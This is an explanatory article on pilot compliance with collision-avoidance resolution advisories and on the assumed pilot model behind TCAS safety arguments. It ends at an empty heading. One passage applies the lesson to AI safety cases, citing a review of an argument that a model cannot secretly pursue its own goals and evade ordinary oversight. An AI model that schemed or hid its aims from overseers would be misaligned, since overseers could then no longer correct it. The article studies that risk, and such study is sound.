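# When oversight assumes that people act on AI advice as it is given: evidence from pilots and collision avoidance

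## What does a collision avoidance system ask of pilots, and what does its safety argument assume?

An airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks imminent, instructs the pilots to change or limit their vertical speed. Large passenger and cargo aircraft now carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which follows fixed rules. Its successor for the same aircraft, ACAS Xa, looks up its advice in a table that engineers computed beforehand by optimisation. A European Union regulation (2025) requires one of the two on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers.

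Some Airbus aircraft have an autopilot that can fly the avoiding manoeuvre. On other aircraft, the crew disconnects the autopilot and flies it by hand. The protection therefore depends on the crew as well as the computer, so engineers had to assume how pilots would respond when they calculated how many collisions the system would prevent. They assumed that pilots would obey every instruction and begin within 5 seconds. Researchers have since collected a large record of what pilots actually do. AI developers now face the same problem when a safety argument depends on a person acting on a machine's output in a particular way, and aviation is an unusually well-documented case of it.

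Airspace designers lay out routes that keep traffic apart, and air traffic controllers maintain minimum distances between individual aircraft. ACAS is for when both fail. The airline industry began work on such a device in 1955, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation safety organisation. Accidents drove the work forward. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. A collision over San Diego in 1978 led the US Federal Aviation Administration to start developing TCAS, and another over Cerritos, California, in 1986 led Congress to make it compulsory. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) put today's rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. Better air traffic control and training account for part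 of that fall.

### From a radio reply to an instruction

TCAS II finds other aircraft through their transponders, radio units that answer an interrogation signal with a coded reply. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. The system calculates the other aircraft's distance from the delay of the reply and gets its altitude from the reply itself. The computer then uses successive distances to work out how fast the two aircraft are closing and how much time is left until the closest point of approach, where they are nearest each other.

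In its simplest form, the time left before two aircraft meet is the distance between them divided by their closing speed. Two jets approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots cover a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so an alert 35 seconds ahead must come when they are almost nine miles apart. A slow light aircraft can come much nearer before the same 35 seconds remain, which is why the system uses time rather than distance.

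Plain division has a weakness, though. If two aircraft drift together slowly, the estimated time can stay long when they are already dangerously near. TCAS II therefore uses a modified time,

t = (r − D²/r) / c,

where r is the distance, c the closing speed and D a safety distance that grows with altitude from 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles. Once r has shrunk to D, the top of the fraction is zero and the alert condition holds however slowly the aircraft are closing. A further test compares their altitudes, and the other aircraft normally counts as a threat only if it meets both tests in the same one-second cycle. The time threshold for an instruction is 15 seconds between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, 25 seconds between altitudes of 5,000 and 10,000 feet, and 35 seconds above 20,000. Below about 1,000 feet the system gives no instructions, because the ground is too close.

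The crew usually hears a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") first, some 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach. They should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it. Most traffic advisories lead to nothing further. If the threat persists, a resolution advisory (RA) follows, instructing the crew to change or limit vertical speed. TCAS II never instructs a crew to turn, because its measurement of direction is too coarse and airliners manoeuvre better vertically.

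The computer chooses the RA in two steps. First, it projects what would happen if its own aircraft climbed or descended, and it normally takes the direction that leaves more vertical room at closest approach. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude where it can. Then it compares the instructions available in that direction and picks the mildest one that still achieves the required gap, which is 300 to 700 feet in most airspace. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required gap is 400 feet, the better direction is down, and the possible instructions range from a limit on the present climb to a descent at 2,500 feet per minute. Each projection assumes that the pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates the aircraft steadily up or down.

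The computer repeats its assessment every second and can strengthen, reverse or weaken the instruction. A reversal comes when the first instruction is failing, for instance because the other aircraft has moved unexpectedly. The main types are these, with the response that safety studies assume:

| Advisory | Spoken words | What the crew must do | Assumed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or Descend | "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend" | Reach 1,500 feet per minute | After 5 s, at 0.25 g |
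| Level Off, as a first advisory | "Level off, level off" | Stop climbing or descending | After 5 s, at 0.25 g |
| Preventive | "Monitor vertical speed" | Stay out of a forbidden range of vertical speeds | No change needed |
| Increase Climb or Increase Descent | "Increase climb, increase climb" | Go from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute | After 2.5 s, at 0.35 g |
| Reversal | "Descend, descend NOW" | Go the other way | After 2.5 s, at 0.35 g |
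| Weakening | "Level off, level off" | Ease off, since the gap is now sufficient | After 2.5 s, at 0.25 g |

If both aircraft carry ACAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that they do not send both crews the same way. If the first unit to choose a direction chooses upward, it transmits a restriction that limits the other to downward instructions. If both choose the same direction at the same instant, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. According to EUROCONTROL, only one of the two crews receives an RA in about 80% of encounters.

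Coordination makes a wrong response more dangerous. A pilot who descends on a Climb advisory heads towards the airspace where the other unit is sending its own crew. For this reason, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, forbids pilots to manoeuvre against an RA. Its letter on the subject singled out coordinated encounters (ICAO, 2022). Pilots must also follow the RA even when a controller has given a conflicting instruction. Only a few warnings take priority over it, such as those for a stall, wind shear or proximity to the ground.

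### The pilot in the calculation

ICAO's technical standards for ACAS also include a model of how pilots respond to advisories, which engineers call the standard pilot model. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), by Sybert Stroeve, a researcher at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), sets it out in full. The model assumes that the pilot follows every advisory in the right direction, responding 5 seconds after a first advisory and 2.5 seconds after any later one. If the vertical speed has to change, the aircraft accelerates towards the required speed at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or at 0.35 g if a later advisory reverses the direction or increases the rate.

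Starting later than the assumed 5 seconds matters more when the advisory gives less warning. Suppose an aircraft in level flight at low altitude receives a Climb advisory 15 seconds before closest approach. The model pilot waits 5 seconds, takes about 3 more to reach 1,500 feet per minute, and has climbed roughly 210 feet when the other aircraft passes. A pilot who starts 5 seconds later has climbed about 85 feet. At high altitude, with 35 seconds of warning, the same delay also reduces the climb by 125 feet, but from a total of about 710.

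The model is a human response model, which describes whether, when, how strongly and how correctly a person acts on a system's output. It is a very simple one because it assumes the same response every time. In a fuller model, the same crew might ignore some advisories, start to respond after 3 seconds on one day and 9 on another, and climb less steeply than instructed.

TCAS II uses the standard pilot model in the projections that select an advisory. Analysts also use it in the validation studies that manufacturers and regulators rely on, where they simulate hundreds of thousands of encounters and move each aircraft as the model pilot would. Stroeve notes that these studies usually represent disobedience only by letting one of the two crews ignore every advisory, so the statistics leave out encounters in which neither crew responds. EUROCONTROL requires pilots to meet nearly the same numbers,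 with a third of a g in place of 0.35 g. The same response is thus both required of pilots and assumed of them, and the assumption is accurate only to the extent that pilots comply.

In *ACAS safety studies*, a review that EUROCONTROL commissioned from the technology company QinetiQ, Carpenter (2004) says that the people who wrote the standards meant their assumptions about pilots to be as realistic as possible, but neither stated nor required that they were true. They were working assumptions for testing the software, which seems reasonable, since a system that fails even with an ideal pilot is not worth having. The problem comes when someone quotes the test result as the safety of the whole arrangement, including the pilots.

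### What the safety argument counts

Mid-air collisions are too rare to count, even in simulation, so analysts count near misses. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally, whether or not anyone on board notices. These distances are larger than any aircraft's cross-section, which Carpenter points out makes the results somewhat pessimistic.

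The benefit of the system is then a risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system / probability of an NMAC without it.

Carpenter gives the example of an airspace with ten collisions a year. A system with a risk ratio of 0.1 would reduce that to one. The system might have failed to prevent the remaining collision, or might have caused it by moving an aircraft out of a safe situation; the ratio includes both kinds. The ratio also measures only relative risk, so two airspaces with the same ratio can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

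A logic risk ratio measures how the software performs under stated conditions, typically with the standard pilot. A system risk ratio also accounts for factors such as crews who do not respond and aircraft without working transponders, and it is much harder to estimate. ICAO's 1997 standards set limits for the logic risk ratio, assuming that the system's own crew flew correctly. The ratio had to be below 0.18 against an aircraft without ACAS, below 0.04 if both aircraft had ACAS and both crews responded, and below 0.32 if both had ACAS but the other crew ignored its advisory. EUROCONTROL gives a logic risk ratio of 4.9% for the current version of TCAS II, which means it reduces risk by a factor of about 20, but notes that this figure comes from models and not from real traffic.

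Such figures serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011) covers the system's operation in European airspace and concludes that ACAS II substantially reduces the overall risk of collision. Fowler and Thomas (2012), in *Safety Case for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the predictions of its efficacy came from simulation because measuring the actual reduction in risk is impractical. With one collision in hundreds of millions of flight hours, an error in the assumptions about pilots could go unnoticed for a long time before there were enough accidents to reveal it.

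Safety analysts use "credit" to mean the amount of risk reduction they attribute to a safeguard. ICAO gives ACAS no credit when it judges whether controllers keep aircraft far enough apart. Carpenter reports that the controllers' separation of aircraft has to be safe enough without collision avoidance. A logic risk ratio, by contrast, gives pilots full credit, because it is calculated as though crews always fly the advisory.

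### Why this bears on AI

In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve argues that TCAS II, a rule-based device from the 1980s, and ACAS Xa are already AI as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency defines it. The agency's definition is broad, covering technology that pursues objectives set by people and generates outputs, including recommendations, that influence its surroundings, and both systems fit it. It also makes little difference to a pilot whether an advisory came from a set of rules or from an optimised table. The agency's framework for AI calls for attention to human agency and oversight, so Stroeve concludes that an evaluation has to cover the software, the other equipment, the people and the conditions they work in as a whole.

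The conclusion does not depend on calling TCAS II an AI system. Except with those Airbus autopilots, an advisory has no effect until a pilot follows it, so measuring the quality of the advice is not enough to measure safety, whichever technique produced the advice. The appeal to the definition is the weaker part of the argument, because the definition also covers a good deal of ordinary software and applying it to TCAS II reveals nothing new about the system.

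AI developers have begun to write safety cases too, and some count human oversight as a safeguard. Human oversight means that people watch, approve, correct or stop an AI system to prevent harm, as when an engineer reads each change a coding agent proposes before it takes effect. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. One premise was that ordinary workplace oversight stops people from causing severe harm, and would therefore stop any AI that is not exceptionally good at concealment. The reviewers found no worked examples or empirical evidence for this premise and called it an intuitive analogy. The safety case relied on overseers without specifying their actions as precisely as the "5 seconds and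 0.25 g" assumed for pilots.

A pilot who receives a resolution advisory should almost always obey it. A person who oversees an AI system is often there to catch its errors, and obeying the system when it is wrong is a mistake. Pilots' compliance rates are therefore weak evidence of how well people supervise AI. ICAO's method is more useful. It specified in numbers how it assumed pilots would respond, so others could use radar recordings to check whether real crews behaved as the safety argument assumes. In EUROCONTROL's recordings, crews were following 55% of first advisories correctly after 8 seconds.

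## How often do pilots do what the advisory says?

The 55% comes from a EUROCONTROL radar study. The same researchers also published a figure of 38% from the same recordings and for the same 8 seconds. A third of crews were flying opposite to the advisory under one of their definitions and 1% under the other, so each figure needs to be read with its definition.

### What the radar recorded

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, analysed twelve months of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busy western and central part of European airspace. When TCAS II issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder reports it to the ground with details of the other aircraft, so they did not have to infer advisories from flight paths. The recordings contained 1,256 first advisories, or roughly one per 7,000 flight hours.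 They discarded corrupted messages and advisories shorter than 8 seconds, which may leave a crew no time to respond, and kept 1,176.

About two thirds of these were Level Off advisories, most of which arise in a routine situation where a controller clears an aircraft to climb to an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft, and it approaches that altitude fast. TCAS II has no information about the clearance, so it projects the climb onwards and predicts a collision. It then instructs the crew to level off sooner than they already planned to. Climb and Descend advisories, which require a real change of plan, made up 23%. The remaining 12% were nearly all "Monitor vertical speed" advisories. These 144 could not be assessed because the radar message omits the speeds that the advisory forbids, so the percentages below refer to 1,032 advisories at most.

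The data have two main weaknesses. First, the radar picture updates every 4 seconds and the messages carry no time stamp, so an advisory may have begun some seconds before it appeared in the recording. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, an article on the first edition of the study, point out that when the recording shows 8 seconds since the advisory, as many as 11 may have passed. This error favours the pilots by giving them extra time to respond. The second weakness partly offsets the first. The tracking software for controllers' screens smooths each aircraft's path, and its estimate of vertical speed can lag behind the aircraft, so a pilot who has just begun to respond may look slower than they were. The researchers filtered the data to reduce this effect. Flight recorder data would be better on both counts, but airlines seldom release it, for logistic, commercial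 and legal reasons.

### Grading against fixed vertical speeds

Method A, the original method, compares the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds with fixed thresholds, regardless of its vertical speed when the advisory came. The thresholds come from *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, for airlines that want to check their own crews. On a Climb advisory, a crew climbing at 1,201 to 2,200 feet per minute has followed it. A slower climb is graded "too weak", a faster one "excessive", and a continued descent "opposite". On a Level Off advisory to a climbing aircraft, the crew must have cut the climb to 300 feet per minute or less. A climb of 301 to 500 feet per minute is too weak a response, and anything faster counts as opposite.

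By this fixed measure, crews had followed 391 advisories (38%) after 8 seconds. They had responded too weakly to 247 (24%) and excessively to 46 (4.5%), and 348 responses (34%) counted as opposite. The last figure attracted attention because opposite responses are the most dangerous kind. In their 2020 article, Drozdowski and Michalski wrote that crews had responded this way to about 40% of Level Off advisories, increasing their vertical speed instead of reducing it, but their later analysis showed that almost none of those crews had increased it.

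Compliance rose over the next few seconds. Of the advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, crews had followed 55% by then, and the share with an opposite response had halved to 17%. Some of that rise could come from shorter advisories dropping out of the sample, but for Level Off advisories this can't explain all of it. Crews had followed 324 of 759 Level Off advisories after 8 seconds, and 435 of the 695 still running after 12. Even if crews had followed none of the 64 that ended in between, the 8-second rate for the rest would have been only 47%, compared with 63% at 12 seconds. Many crews were evidently still levelling off when their responses were graded at 8 seconds.

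Climb and Descend advisories showed no such improvement. Crews had followed 24% of them after 8 seconds, 26% after 12 and 19% after 16.

### Why "opposite" fell from 34% to 1%

When EUROCONTROL published the first edition in October 2020, expert readers objected that a pilot cannot change an aircraft's vertical speed instantly. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, close to the reported average for these encounters, when its crew receives a Level Off advisory. The standard pilot model assumes that the pilot responds after 5 seconds and then changes the vertical speed by 483 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, a pilot who does exactly this has reduced the climb rate by 1,448 feet per minute, and the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute.

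Since 650 is above 500, the fixed measure classes this response as opposite, the worst possible grade, even though the pilot did exactly what the safety calculation assumes. A model pilot would get the same grade in any aircraft that was climbing or descending faster than about 1,950 feet per minute when the Level Off advisory came.

Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added another method, Method B, which adjusts the target to the situation. It has four steps:

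1. Take the vertical speed at the moment of the advisory.
2. Work out what the model pilot could have reached from there, with 3 seconds of acceleration by the eighth second or 7 by the twelfth, and allow 300 feet per minute for radar error.
3. Use that speed as the target, unless the advisory's own required speed, with the same allowance, is easier to meet.
4. If the aircraft has missed the target, look at how its vertical speed has changed since the advisory. A change of more than 300 feet per minute in the right direction is a weak response, a smaller change either way is no response, and a change of more than 300 in the wrong direction is opposite.

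For the airliner in the example, the target after 8 seconds is a climb of no more than 952 feet per minute. Here is how the two measures would grade four different pilots of that aircraft:

| Climb after 8 s (feet per minute) | What the pilot has done | Fixed measure | Adjusted measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Cut the climb about as fast as the model pilot | Opposite | Following |
| 1,500 | Started to cut it, but too slowly | Opposite | Weak |
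| 2,100 | Nothing | Opposite | No response |
| 2,600 | Steepened the climb | Opposite | Opposite |

The fixed measure is based on which way the aircraft is moving. Only the adjusted measure, which is based on which way the pilot changed that motion, can show whether the pilot manoeuvred against the advisory.

By the adjusted measure, crews were following 55% of advisories after 8 seconds. They responded weakly to 31%, not at all to 9%, in the opposite direction to 1% and excessively to 4%. These percentages are based on 894 advisories, not 1,032. The 894 include all 270 Climb and Descend advisories but only 624 of the 759 Level Off advisories. Exactly 624 Level Off advisories lasted 16 seconds or more, so the authors appear to have left out the shorter ones by mistake. Crews might respond differently to long advisories, so the change of sample could in principle explain part of the fall in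 opposite responses.

The study also applies the adjusted measure to the full set and breaks the results down by whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending. Those counts add up to 1,029 advisories, the original 1,032 minus three "Maintain vertical speed" advisories. Crews followed 561 of them, responded weakly to 318, did not respond to 94, went the opposite way on 10 and responded too strongly to 46. The percentages are the same as before. The change in definition alone reduced the number of opposite responses from 348 to 10.

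About half of the difference, 173 advisories, went to "following", and the other 165 went to the categories for a weak response or none. So after the correction, many of these crews count as having followed the advisory, but nearly as many count as having responded late, gently or not at all.

| Advisory | Number | Fixed: followed | Fixed: too weak | Fixed: opposite | Adjusted: following | Adjusted: weak | Adjusted: none | Adjusted: opposite |
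|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 57% | 18% | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 65% | 6% | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% |
| Level Off | 759 | 43% | 11% | 42% | 63% | 28% | 4% | under 1% |
| All three | 1,029 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% |

*Shares after 8 seconds, calculated from the study's counts. The remaining responses were excessive.*

The adjusted measure can also miss errors, because it records the pilot's response only at 8 seconds. IATA and EUROCONTROL warn that some pilots start in the wrong direction and correct themselves within seconds, so 1% is a low estimate of how often pilots first move the wrong way.

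### Climb and Descend advisories

Allowing for starting speed makes much less difference for Climb and Descend advisories. With that allowance, crews were following 31% of them rather than 24%, and did not respond at all to 23%.

The 38 aircraft that were flying level when the advisory came give the clearest test, because they had no existing climb or descent that could hinder compliance or be mistaken for it. After 8 seconds, two crews were following the advisory, 11 had responded weakly, 24 had not responded and one had gone the wrong way. By comparison, 40% of the 73 aircraft that were already climbing when they received a Climb advisory counted as following it. Some of those crews may have done nothing, since an aircraft already climbing at 1,300 feet per minute meets the target without any change. Thirty-eight cases is a small sample, but the results from a larger one would have to be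 very different to be reassuring.

Lateness does not explain these failures either. The researchers graded the same crews again after 12 seconds. Of the 63 that had not responded to a Climb or Descend advisory after 8 seconds, 22 saw the advisory end before the second grading. None of the other 41 was following the advisory by then: 36 had still not responded, four had moved the wrong way and one had responded weakly. Late compliance was more common with Level Off advisories, where 78 of the 177 crews with a weak response after 8 seconds were following the advisory after 12. A model that only lengthened the pilot's delay would therefore fit the Level Off data tolerably well but the Climb and Descend data badly.

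Response rates varied with the type of operation. Airline crews showed no response to 15% of their Climb and Descend advisories, compared with 38% for business aircraft. The share was higher still for military and miscellaneous flights, but they received only 24 advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski found no significant difference between aircraft registered in Europe and those registered elsewhere, and little difference between aircraft types once they allowed for small samples.

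The researchers also compared how close the aircraft came when crews followed the advisory and when they did not respond, using encounters with a single advisory in which the two aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. On Descend advisories, the average vertical gap was 393 feet when the crew followed and 250 feet when they did not respond. On Climb advisories, the averages were 625 feet and 297 feet, and in one case of no response the gap was 24 feet. Gaps were larger on average when crews followed, as one would expect, but the averages for those crews come from only five Descend encounters and two Climb encounters. For Level Off advisories they found no clear pattern, which makes sense if most of those aircraft were going to stop 1,000 feet apart anyway.

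### When the first advisory changes

TCAS II issued a second advisory in 169 cases. Crews followed 48% of these by the fixed measure, the only one applied here, compared with 38% of first advisories. But most second advisories were weakening advisories, and crews often failed to ease off, exceeding the permitted vertical speed in 63 of 138 cases.

The important cases are those in which the first advisory was not enough. Only 29 second advisories told the crew to climb or descend, to do so faster, or to reverse direction. Crews responded too weakly to 14 of them, and their responses to another 4 were classed as opposite. Starting speed is a weaker explanation here. The standard model allows 2.5 seconds before a pilot responds to a later advisory, so by the eighth second the model pilot has had time to change vertical speed by at least 2,650 feet per minute. As Michalski and Drozdowski say,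 the result is particularly concerning, but the evidence is limited. Most of the 29 were ordinary Climb or Descend advisories that replaced a milder one. Only six were true reversals or increases, and crews followed three of those.

### Other measurements

Onboard recordings show the timing of a response far better than radar does. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* summarises 79 advisories that four European airlines recorded between 2002 and 2004. The average delay was close to the standard 5 seconds for first advisories and slightly longer than the standard for later ones, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. Accelerations were mostly lower than in the standard model.

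This is compatible with the radar study, although the two seem to conflict. The average delay leaves out pilots who never responded, and an average of 5 seconds means that roughly half of those who responded started later than the model assumes. Small shortfalls in timing and acceleration also add up. A pilot in level flight who starts half a second late and accelerates at 0.2 g instead of 0.25 g reaches about 965 feet per minute 8 seconds after the advisory. The adjusted measure requires 1,148, so this fairly good response counts as weak.

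An earlier radar study, EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II performance in European TMAs* (2009), covered three terminal areas, the controlled airspace around major airports, in the winter of 2007–2008. Crews complied with 27 of 46 Climb and Descend advisories, or 59%. With so few cases, sampling error alone is about 14 percentage points either way. The study classifies crews only as complying or not, with no threshold in feet per minute, so its 59% is not comparable with the 31% above. It also gives separate rates for Climb (38%) and Descend (50%), but these cannot average to 59% and make sense only as the shares of crews who did *not* comply. All 19 failures occurred at low altitude and involved another aircraft without TCAS. Most were by crews of charter business jets.

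American figures vary just as much. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) quotes a study of the Boston area in which pilots met the design assumptions for both promptness and vertical speed in only 13% of cases. In another 64% they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 23% they manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Lee and Wolpert note that some of the opposite cases may involve pilots flying under visual flight rules, who avoid traffic by sight. I would not put much weight on the 23% without knowing the thresholds behind it, given what happened to the European 34%.

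Pilots can respond to advisories in time when conditions are favourable, as NASA showed in an early simulator trial reported in *Pilots' use of a traffic alert and collision-avoidance system (TCAS 2)*. Three groups of crews flew eight simulated airline flights with different amounts of traffic information on their displays, while a fourth group flew without TCAS. The crews with TCAS responded within the times assumed in its logic, and the extra information made no difference to their speed or accuracy. But they met many conflicts within a few flights, whereas a real crew may go years without an advisory. They also used the display to manoeuvre around traffic before any advisory came, which today's rules forbid.

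### One set of advisories, four compliance rates

The choice of definition matters so much that the same 270 Climb and Descend advisories in the EUROCONTROL study can yield almost any answer:

| What counts as compliance after 8 seconds | Share of crews |
|---|---|
| The aircraft has reached the required vertical speed without exceeding it (fixed measure) | 24% |
| The crew has done about as well as the model pilot (adjusted measure) | 31% |
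| The response is following, weak or excessive, so at least in the right direction | 73% |
| The crew has not manoeuvred against the advisory | 97% |

Much of the disagreement between studies disappears when they are compared on whether crews responded rather than how well. The Boston pilots moved in the right direction in 77% of cases, close to the European 73%. The response rates in the terminal-area study (59%) and a US analysis (62%) are somewhat lower. A pilot survey implies that crews don't follow only about 11% of advisories, but it relies on self-reports.

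Lengthening the time window from 8 to 12 seconds adds 20 percentage points to the fixed measure for Level Off advisories and almost nothing for Climb and Descend. All these rates cover only crews who received an advisory. In a two-week sample of airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that TCAS II was out of operation on 1.4% of flights and set to give only traffic advisories on another 0.6%.

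The adjusted measure is the relevant one for a safety argument built on the standard pilot model, because it compares each crew with the model pilot. Crews matched that pilot on roughly half of first advisories and on about three in ten Climb and Descend advisories (between 26% and 37%, allowing for sampling error). Most crews fell short on Climb and Descend advisories under both measures and at every time checked, so that finding is solid. It is also fairly safe to say that few crews were manoeuvring against the advisory after 8 seconds, and that a crew who had not responded to a Climb or Descend advisory by then was unlikely to do so in the next four seconds.

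Weak responses are harder to interpret because they include both a pilot who misses the target rate by 50 feet per minute and one who barely moves the aircraft. Radar that updates every 4 seconds cannot distinguish the two well. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a study summary last revised in March 2025, says, as the study does, that airborne recordings may be needed to decide which measure describes pilots better.

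## Why do pilots delay, weaken or refuse an advisory?

Radar recordings don't show why crews act as they do, so EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed pilots anonymously online. *TCAS RA not Followed* (Blajev, 2017) reports that 3,800 pilots answered, of whom 1,387 had experienced an RA in the previous five years. When asked whether they had been involved in an RA that was "not possible to follow" or "not precisely followed", 194 of the 1,321 who answered (15%) said yes.

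Blajev then estimated the share of advisories that pilots had not followed. The 1,321 pilots had experienced at least 2,048 advisories, counting "three or more" as three. Only 139 of the 194 said how many they had not followed. Assuming that the others would have answered in the same proportions, he arrived at 229, or 11% of the total. The 229 include some that no crew could have followed.

### The reasons pilots gave

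| Reason for not following | Answers | Share | Blajev's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the other aircraft in sight, or avoided it visually | 59 | 45% | Not valid |
| Advisory ended before the crew could respond | 20 | 15% | Possibly legitimate |
| Too close to the ground | 14 | 11% | Allowed by ICAO |
| Did not trust the system | 6 | 5% | Possibly legitimate |
| Parallel or closely spaced runways | 6 | 5% | Possibly legitimate |
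| Contradictory instruction from a controller | 5 | 4% | Not valid |
| Heard the other pilot reacting | 4 | 3% | Not valid |
| Another alert, or limits of aircraft performance | 4 | 3% | Allowed by ICAO |
| All others | 13 | 10% | Not valid |

At least 98 of these 131 answers describe a decision not to follow the advisory as given. Only seven describe a crew that missed the advisory, became distracted, or flew the response late or wrongly. The true share of such errors is probably higher, since pilots can't report an advisory they never noticed. Still, deliberate refusal is common.

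Blajev concludes that about 38% of the refusals might be legitimate. This estimate is generous because it treats the advisory as false for all six pilots who ticked "I did not trust the TCAS RA system". It also includes refusals involving parallel runways, for which ICAO makes no exception. Counting only the refusals covered by ICAO's exceptions and those where the advisory ended too soon gives 29%.

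Altitude made a large difference. Of the advisories pilots did not follow, 46% occurred below 3,000 feet, compared with only 14% of those they followed. More than half of the refusals by pilots who could see the other aircraft also occurred below 3,000 feet, where aircraft fly slowly, small aircraft are common and airline crews are busy landing.

### Why the survey and the radar disagree

Estimates of non-compliance before the survey ranged from 1% to 35%. IATA got the lowest figures, 1% for Europe and 4% worldwide, by searching incident databases for key words, which finds only reported events. The 35% figure came from 2011 data from European en-route airspace and included every inappropriate vertical speed.

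A similar difference in definition explains much of the gap between the survey's 11% and the radar figures. In the survey, 46% of the pilots who had not followed an advisory made no manoeuvre, 35% manoeuvred too weakly, 13% too strongly and 6% in the opposite direction. Pilots therefore reported no response to about 5% of all advisories and a weak response to about 4%. In the European radar study, the corresponding shares were 9% and 31%. The radar study's share was less than twice the survey's for no response, but about eight times the survey's for weak responses. A pilot who starts to climb two seconds late and a little too gently probably remembers following the advisory.

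Pilots may also remember dramatic events better. Climb and Descend advisories made up 52% of those that pilots remembered following, compared with 23% of all first advisories in the European radar data, though the survey covered pilots worldwide. Pilots also had reason to keep quiet, because many of the actions they reported broke the rules. First officers gave 47% of the accounts of advisories not followed and 41% of those of advisories followed. Blajev thinks this could be because people are more willing to report what someone else did.

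The survey is therefore good evidence of why pilots refuse advisories, but weak evidence of how often their responses fall short of what the advisory calls for. It provides almost no information about the gentle, late responses that make up most of the shortfall seen on radar.

### Most advisories come when nothing is wrong

American radar data help explain why a crew might doubt an advisory. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examined 36,689 RAs from five busy terminal areas. In about 66% of them, the aircraft passed with the 500 feet of vertical separation that American rules allow between an aircraft under visual flight rules and one under instrument flight rules. TCAS II's altitude threshold is at least 600 feet, so two such aircraft will set off an advisory whenever they come close enough horizontally,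 even if both are where they should be. Another 7% of the RAs involved aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart.

*A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) reports a later analysis of American data, in which the share at 500 feet was 51% and 12% of advisories occurred on approaches to parallel runways. ICAO calls an advisory "unnecessary" if the system met its specification but there was no risk of collision. Pilots and engineers often call this a "nuisance alert".

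These percentages overstate the burden on crews. Olszta and Olson found that in 80% to 85% of the encounters at standard spacing, TCAS II told the crew only to reduce their vertical speed or to avoid changing it. The designers intended "Monitor vertical speed" to warn crews flying level 500 feet apart not to move towards each other. Such advisories place almost no burden on a crew. Climb and Descend advisories are a greater burden when they interrupt a normal flight, especially a landing.

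Crews respond much less often to those advisories. Londner and Moss studied 80,955 encounters that began with a Climb or Descend advisory. They counted a crew as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, a far more lenient test than the European one.

| Situation | Crews responding |
|---|---|
| All encounters | 56% |
| Approach to parallel runways | 45% |
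| Advisory opposite to the aircraft's current climb or descent | 29% |
| Both of these together | 7% |

Nearly all the encounters in the last row were Climb advisories to aircraft descending to land. Following one normally means abandoning the landing and flying another approach, and crews often have the aircraft on the other runway in sight. Some of the contrast comes from the definition, because an aircraft already descending at 400 feet per minute counts as following a Descend advisory even if the pilot does nothing. Slow reactions don't easily explain the 7%, since 15 seconds is three times the delay in the standard pilot model.

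### False alerts at Washington Reagan

A nuisance alert concerns a real aircraft that poses no danger, but pilots sometimes also receive alerts about aircraft that do not exist. The Washington Times (2025) reported that at least a dozen flights approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received such alerts on the morning of 1 March 2025. Some crews broke off their landings. A month earlier, 67 people had died in a mid-air collision near the same airport.

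At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the US Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses, despite an earlier FAA warning (Fortune, 2025). The acting head of the FAA, Chris Rocheleau, agreed that this was accurate when asked (FlightGlobal). The Secret Service denied involvement (Flying, *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*). But House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote in a letter that the FAA had determined that the Secret Service operated its system outside the agreed requirements.

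The crews who went around followed the rules. Failing to see another aircraft through the window would have been weak evidence that none was there.

### Checking before obeying

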